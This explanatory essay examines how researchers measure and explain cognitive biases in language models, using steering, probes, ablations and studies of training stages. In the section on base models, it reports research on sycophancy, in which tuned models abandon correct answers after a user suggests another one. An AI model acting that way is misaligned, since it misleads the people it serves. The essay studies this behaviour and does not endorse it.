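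Steering can make a model look less biased by making its answers less coherent. In early tests, strong steering removed the measured bias, but at strengths of 1 or more, accuracy fell to zero on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France. In later tests on 25 benchmarks, steering Qwen against errors of judgement lowered its scores by 19.0 points on average. Llama's scores fell by almost nothing, but it was steered much more weakly, which reduced its bias by only 5 to 9%.

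### Readable but unused

Another common tool is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a learned weighted sum of the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the network may never use it. For instance, a network could store the language of a prompt even when its answer doesn't depend on the language.

The probe may also detect something other than the intended concept. The first probes in *CogBias* distinguished biased from neutral prompts with over 99% accuracy, even at layer 0, where the network has barely begun to process the text, because they had learned to detect an instruction that appeared only in the neutral prompts. In a second version, both prompts described the same mental shortcut, but one recommended trusting it and the other warned against it. Average accuracy was still 97.8%, but these probes distinguish the two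 kinds of advice and may not detect whether the model will give a biased answer.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, give an example of information that models seem to have but fail to use. They trained probes on about 16,000 syllogisms and found that both validity and believability were easiest to read around three-quarters of the way through the network. They computed a direction from biased errors to correct answers and used it to steer eight small models. Adding the direction gave the best balance of accuracy and bias in four models, subtracting it did so in two, and neither helped in the other two.

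Valentino and colleagues found that the sign of the direction controlled the balance between accuracy on valid and on invalid arguments. If the direction had represented reasoning without regard to content, adding it should have improved accuracy on both. They therefore decided whether to add or subtract it for each syllogism by checking whether most of the earlier syllogisms with the most similar activations were valid. This improved accuracy by up to 15 points in models that had not responded before, so the activations contained information about validity that the models had not fully used in their answers. However, the most similar activations may have come from syllogisms of the same form, in which case the method may match familiar forms without the model having worked out their validity.

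*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three criteria for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The third criterion suggests a further test of belief bias. If a model wrongly treats "all evergreens are pines" as true, its representation of truth should mark that sentence as true, and the model should too readily accept invalid arguments with that conclusion.

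### Unusual states

Steering a network or removing its activations can also put it into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Yavuz (2026) shows how misleading this can be in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct option's lead in logits by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so the 12 neurons appeared to hold knowledge about capitals.

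Yavuz then replaced their values with those from other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a size of 2.53. The rest of the network relied on this constant signal, so removing it did damage, but the signal showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city. The same concern applies to the uncertainty feature in the discovery game, since setting it to zero wrecked the model's play altogether. Replacing an activation with its value from another ordinary prompt avoids this problem, although the new combination of activations may still be unusual.

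### Several accounts of one network

Even an intervention that works as intended may not single out one explanation. Suppose the logit for "valid" is 2a + b, where a and b are activations, and a third activation c has no effect on it. Adding (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) or (0, 2, 0) to the three activations each raises the logit by 2, so the result can't show which direction the network normally uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a general version of this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026). If some directions have no effect on later layers, and those layers respond approximately linearly to small changes, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

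They also tested this on two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness. Vectors from two methods had similarities of only −0.54 to 0.32, yet produced texts that scored similarly on the trait. This is strong evidence only where both vectors clearly changed the text, because two ineffective vectors would also give similar scores.

The problem extends to groups of neurons. In another experiment, Yavuz used questions that require an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba to reach the answer "Scar". Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate step often made models prefer that step ("Simba") as the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where this happened, two separate subsets of the 12 neurons could each change the answer alone. This was much more common when the model had been unsure of its original answer.

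Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations.

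Such tiny networks differ greatly from language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once, but the number rose steeply with the size of the network. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

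A stricter test, called causal abstraction, requires the explanation to predict the effects of interventions. Changing a step in the proposed procedure must have the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this test is uninformative if researchers may match steps to activations in any way they like. With sufficiently flexible mappings, a proposed procedure predicted over 80% of the effects of interventions even in untrained networks with random parameters. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts causal abstraction as a necessary condition but argues that it needs further theory, partly because an explanation can only pass or fail, and many explanations are partly right.

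One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe an exchange in which critics objected that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. The defenders answered that their explanation still predicted and controlled the network's behaviour. Prediction and control are a reasonable standard for reducing a bias, but they are less helpful for choosing between cognitive explanations, because a steering vector can reduce the bias whether the model confuses validity with truth or falls back on belief.

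Geiger and colleagues reply that researchers should limit the permitted mappings and judge explanations by how well they generalise and predict. Many of the competing accounts also differ only in details that a cognitive explanation doesn't specify. For example, the fallback explanation predicts no bias on easy syllogisms and the confusion explanation predicts some, whichever group of neurons carries the belief.

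## Does it help to know which stage of training produced the bias?

A language model may show a bias simply because its training text contains people's biased forecasts and opinions. This is an alternative to every cognitive explanation, and it assumes no process of judgement. On this view, a model picks up investors' habit of expecting price rises to continue in the same way as it picks up their vocabulary.

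Knowing where a bias came from doesn't tell us how the model now computes it. Suppose a model learned from market commentary to predict that rises will continue. It may now estimate a trend and project it, or it may rely on the last figure and neglect the older ones. A reminder of the older figures should reduce the error only in the second case. That neglect could itself have come from commentary, later training or the network's design.

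Knowing which stage of training produced a bias can rule out some explanations for it. If a model has the bias before any training on human feedback, that training didn't create it. Untrained networks already give more influence to the first and last tokens of a prompt, so imitation can't be the only reason models neglect the middle.

### More bias after instruction tuning

An early answer was that instruction tuning is largely responsible. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned models on three biases, including the certainty effect. In one example, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second choice only multiplies both chances by four, but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The bias score is the increase in the share of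 choices that go to the $3,000 option.

The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned version 0.24, and a later version trained on human feedback 0.67. Mistral 7B rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. Most scores for belief bias rose too. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* mentions contrary evidence from Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

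The comparison is imperfect because Itzhak and colleagues read the tuned models' answers from their generated text, but for base models they calculated which of several ready-made answers was most likely. Some base models may also not have been doing the task. In questions about another bias, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, and a model that ignores the options can't show a bias that depends on their content. When the prompt began with a few unrelated choices and their answers, such as one between a white and a black shirt, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the tuned version. The other base models still scored low after such examples, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the whole difference.

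### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the origin of biases more directly with a method they call cross-tuning. They used two base models, each normally paired with a different instruction dataset. OLMo-7B is paired with Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and T5-11B with Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model on each dataset and ran every combination with three random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases on a scale from −1 to 1, with positive scores for errors in the same direction as people's.

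If the instruction data cause the biases, models trained on the same dataset should have similar bias scores, whatever their base model. If pretraining causes them, models with the same base should have similar scores, whatever their instruction data. If the two interact in a more complicated way, neither grouping should show clearly similar scores.

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point and measured the average distance between models. It was 1.18 for models with the same base and 1.33 for models with different bases. It was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 when the instruction data differed. They summarised how well the groups separated with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are tight and far apart. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data and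 0.014 when grouped at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets also grouped more by base model than by instruction data.

So the base model mattered more than the choice of instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score, and models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text, so the result can't show that the text was responsible.

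Cross-tuning also compares one dataset with another, and not tuning with no tuning. If both datasets bring out a bias merely by teaching the model to answer questions, swapping them will change nothing, even though the bias would be absent without tuning. The scores of the original models suggest that something like this happened:

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
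| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models scored close to zero, and large scores appeared only after tuning. In the two rows where OLMo and T5 went in opposite directions, most models kept their base model's direction after the swap. Pretraining seems to have influenced the direction of these biases, while tuning made them visible. The instruction data had some effect of its own, because grouping by dataset did better than chance when Itzhak and colleagues compared individual scenarios instead of whole biases. Randomness in training also mattered, since even averages over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the original tuned models.

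### Base models that can't take the test

Two 2026 studies with overlapping authors show how much the answer depends on measurement. Both tested whether a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is B, makes a model abandon a correct answer. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of five models identical prompts. Four of the base models switched to the suggested answer only 0.2 to 4% as often as their tuned versions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times, and the tuned version switched about 5,950 times. The researchers concluded that tuning largely shapes this weakness.

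But a model can only abandon a correct answer if it first gives one. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. In plain text, which both base and tuned models can read, base models often followed the cues, and tuning significantly reduced this in four of the six.

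After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Tuning can therefore bring out a bias that is absent from the tuning examples. In three of five tuned models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69 to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into a tuned model hardly changed its behaviour, so tuning doesn't seem to have built the bias into those heads. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, increased the cues' influence in 12 of 13 comparisons.

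On this evidence, the heads formed during pretraining, instruction tuning led the model to use them in conversations, and reinforcement learning strengthened the effect, so no single stage produced the bias. This history also doesn't establish which process the heads carry out, because heads that existed before tuning could be treating the suggested answer as a hint or simply copying its letter.

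Later training may affect biases that depend on wording more than it affects stable ones. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and counted an answer as dominant if it came up in more than 65% of runs. In the pretrained Olmo-3-7B, 9.8% of questions had a dominant answer that remained after rewording and 8.0% had one that did not. After all later training, the figures were 12.6% and 38.9%. Later training may make answers more uniform in general, which would push more of them over the 65% threshold. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a dominant answer on 77.7% and 54.5% of questions, and most of these also disappeared with rewording.

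### The pull of likely text

Training can also cause errors that no human text contains. Nobody needs to have miscounted a list of 29 letters as 30 for a model to do so. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, explain such errors by the task of predicting text. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximises

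P(input | output) × P(output).

The last term, P(output), is how likely the output is as a piece of text. It shouldn't matter when only one output is correct, because P(input | output) is then zero for all others. But a network's estimates are imprecise, so wrong outputs keep some probability, and the network can produce one of them if it is more likely as text than the correct output.

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a message saying that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and it answered "changed". Suppose its reading of the cipher favoured "chanted" by 10 to 1, but "changed" was 50 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying these odds would give 5 to 1 in favour of "changed".

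The account's distinctive prediction, that models do worse when the correct answer is an improbable string, also held when McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 reverse the order of the words in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), they made the unlikely sentences by taking likely ones from a news site, replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, and shuffling the words into strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" A limit on how many words the model can attend to wouldn't predict the gap, because the lists were equally long.

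Reasoning models did better but still showed the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Earlier models had been much worse at rare versions of a task, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order, than at common ones. This gap mostly disappeared in o1-preview, but it returned when all the words began with the same letter, which made sorting harder.

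Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used nonsense words to make the answers even less likely. With each letter shifted by three places, GPT-4o decoded all the messages in ordinary English and 28% of those in nonsense words. The reasoning model QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense. It often treated its result as suspect because the words weren't English, and ran out of space before giving a final answer. That suspicion is reasonable in ordinary life, since decoded messages usually make sense. But GPT-4o also encoded 64% of the English texts and only 4% of the nonsense. Encoded text looks like gibberish either way, so familiarity with the input mattered too. *CipherBank* (2025) likewise reports that models decrypted structured text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than less structured private data.

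None of these tests included the leading models of 2026. Simple ciphers may now be too easy to reveal the effect, just as the easier sorting task was too easy to reveal it in o1-preview.

McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two probabilities separately, so their account doesn't specify the procedure, but it does provide a useful control. If a company's justified sales forecast is 97 and a model answers 100, the model may have overreacted to a rise or may just be biased toward common round numbers. Multiplying every figure in the record by 1.07 would raise the justified forecast to about 104. A model that overreacts should then answer 107, while one biased toward round numbers could still answer 100.

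### What counts against imitation

If models simply imitated human errors, their biases should go in the same direction as human biases. The reversed biases in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* are therefore evidence against simple imitation. They are weaker evidence against learning from text in general, because books and articles also contain warnings about biases, and a model that learned from those warnings could overcorrect.

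Some apparent reversals may also have a simpler explanation. In the table above, tuned OLMo's −0.32 means that it accepted fewer valid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments about invented things. Its 0.53 means that it rejected more invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions than invalid arguments about invented things. Both would happen if OLMo answered "invalid" more often to arguments about real things, regardless of what it believed about them.

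Errors on newly generated numbers, such as those in Qwen3-32B's forecasts, rule out a remembered answer. They don't rule out a habit learned from text, because a model trained on thousands of articles predicting that rises will continue can do the same with new figures. The success of fine-tuning doesn't show whether the bias is such a habit either.

Imitation could also mean only repeating common phrases, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) contains evidence against that version. Across 42 open models, people were more accurate on questions where models favoured the correct answer more strongly, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of model preference. Controlling for how common and predictable the wording was left this difference almost unchanged, at 4.9 points instead of 5.0. Models could still have learned the shared pattern from features of human writing deeper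 than word frequency.

The evidence for imitation is better for social stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed models through more than 780 saved stages of training. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotyped preferences developed mostly within the first 7% of pretraining. These preferences were stronger for pairs of words that occurred together more often in the training text, and this correlation was absent before training began. Anchoring and extrapolation are harder to study this way, because researchers can't find them by counting pairs of words.

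### What a training experiment would need to vary

A correlation between a bias and the training text doesn't prove that the text caused the bias. To test that, researchers would have to change the training text and keep the network's design, size and training procedure the same. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training text, but the changes were broad, such as leaving out Reddit or filtering for quality. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their benchmarks, but it reduced racial bias on one and increased it on the other.

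Differences in bias between training runs can also arise by chance. Filtering one corpus for quality raised the overall bias score on one benchmark by 3.70 percentage points. But when Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models trained on the same text with different random seeds, the overall score on that benchmark varied by 3.94 points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. The filtering comparison used only one training run per corpus, so the 3.70-point increase could be due to chance.

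To trace a bias in extrapolation to a stage of training, researchers could make three versions of one corpus that differ only in their passages about trends. The writers would expect trends to continue in the first version and to reverse in the second, and the third would omit these passages. Researchers could train several models on each version with different random seeds to see how much of the difference is chance. They would also need to test each model before tuning, after tuning on data with such forecasts, and after tuning on data without them, using one format that all the models can handle, tuned or not.

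If imitation is the cause, the direction of the error should follow the corpus, even on new series of numbers. If the network's design or the task of predicting text is the cause, overreaction should appear in all three versions. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with the reminder of older figures on each model that overreacts, because two models could learn the same error from the same corpus and still produce it through different computations.
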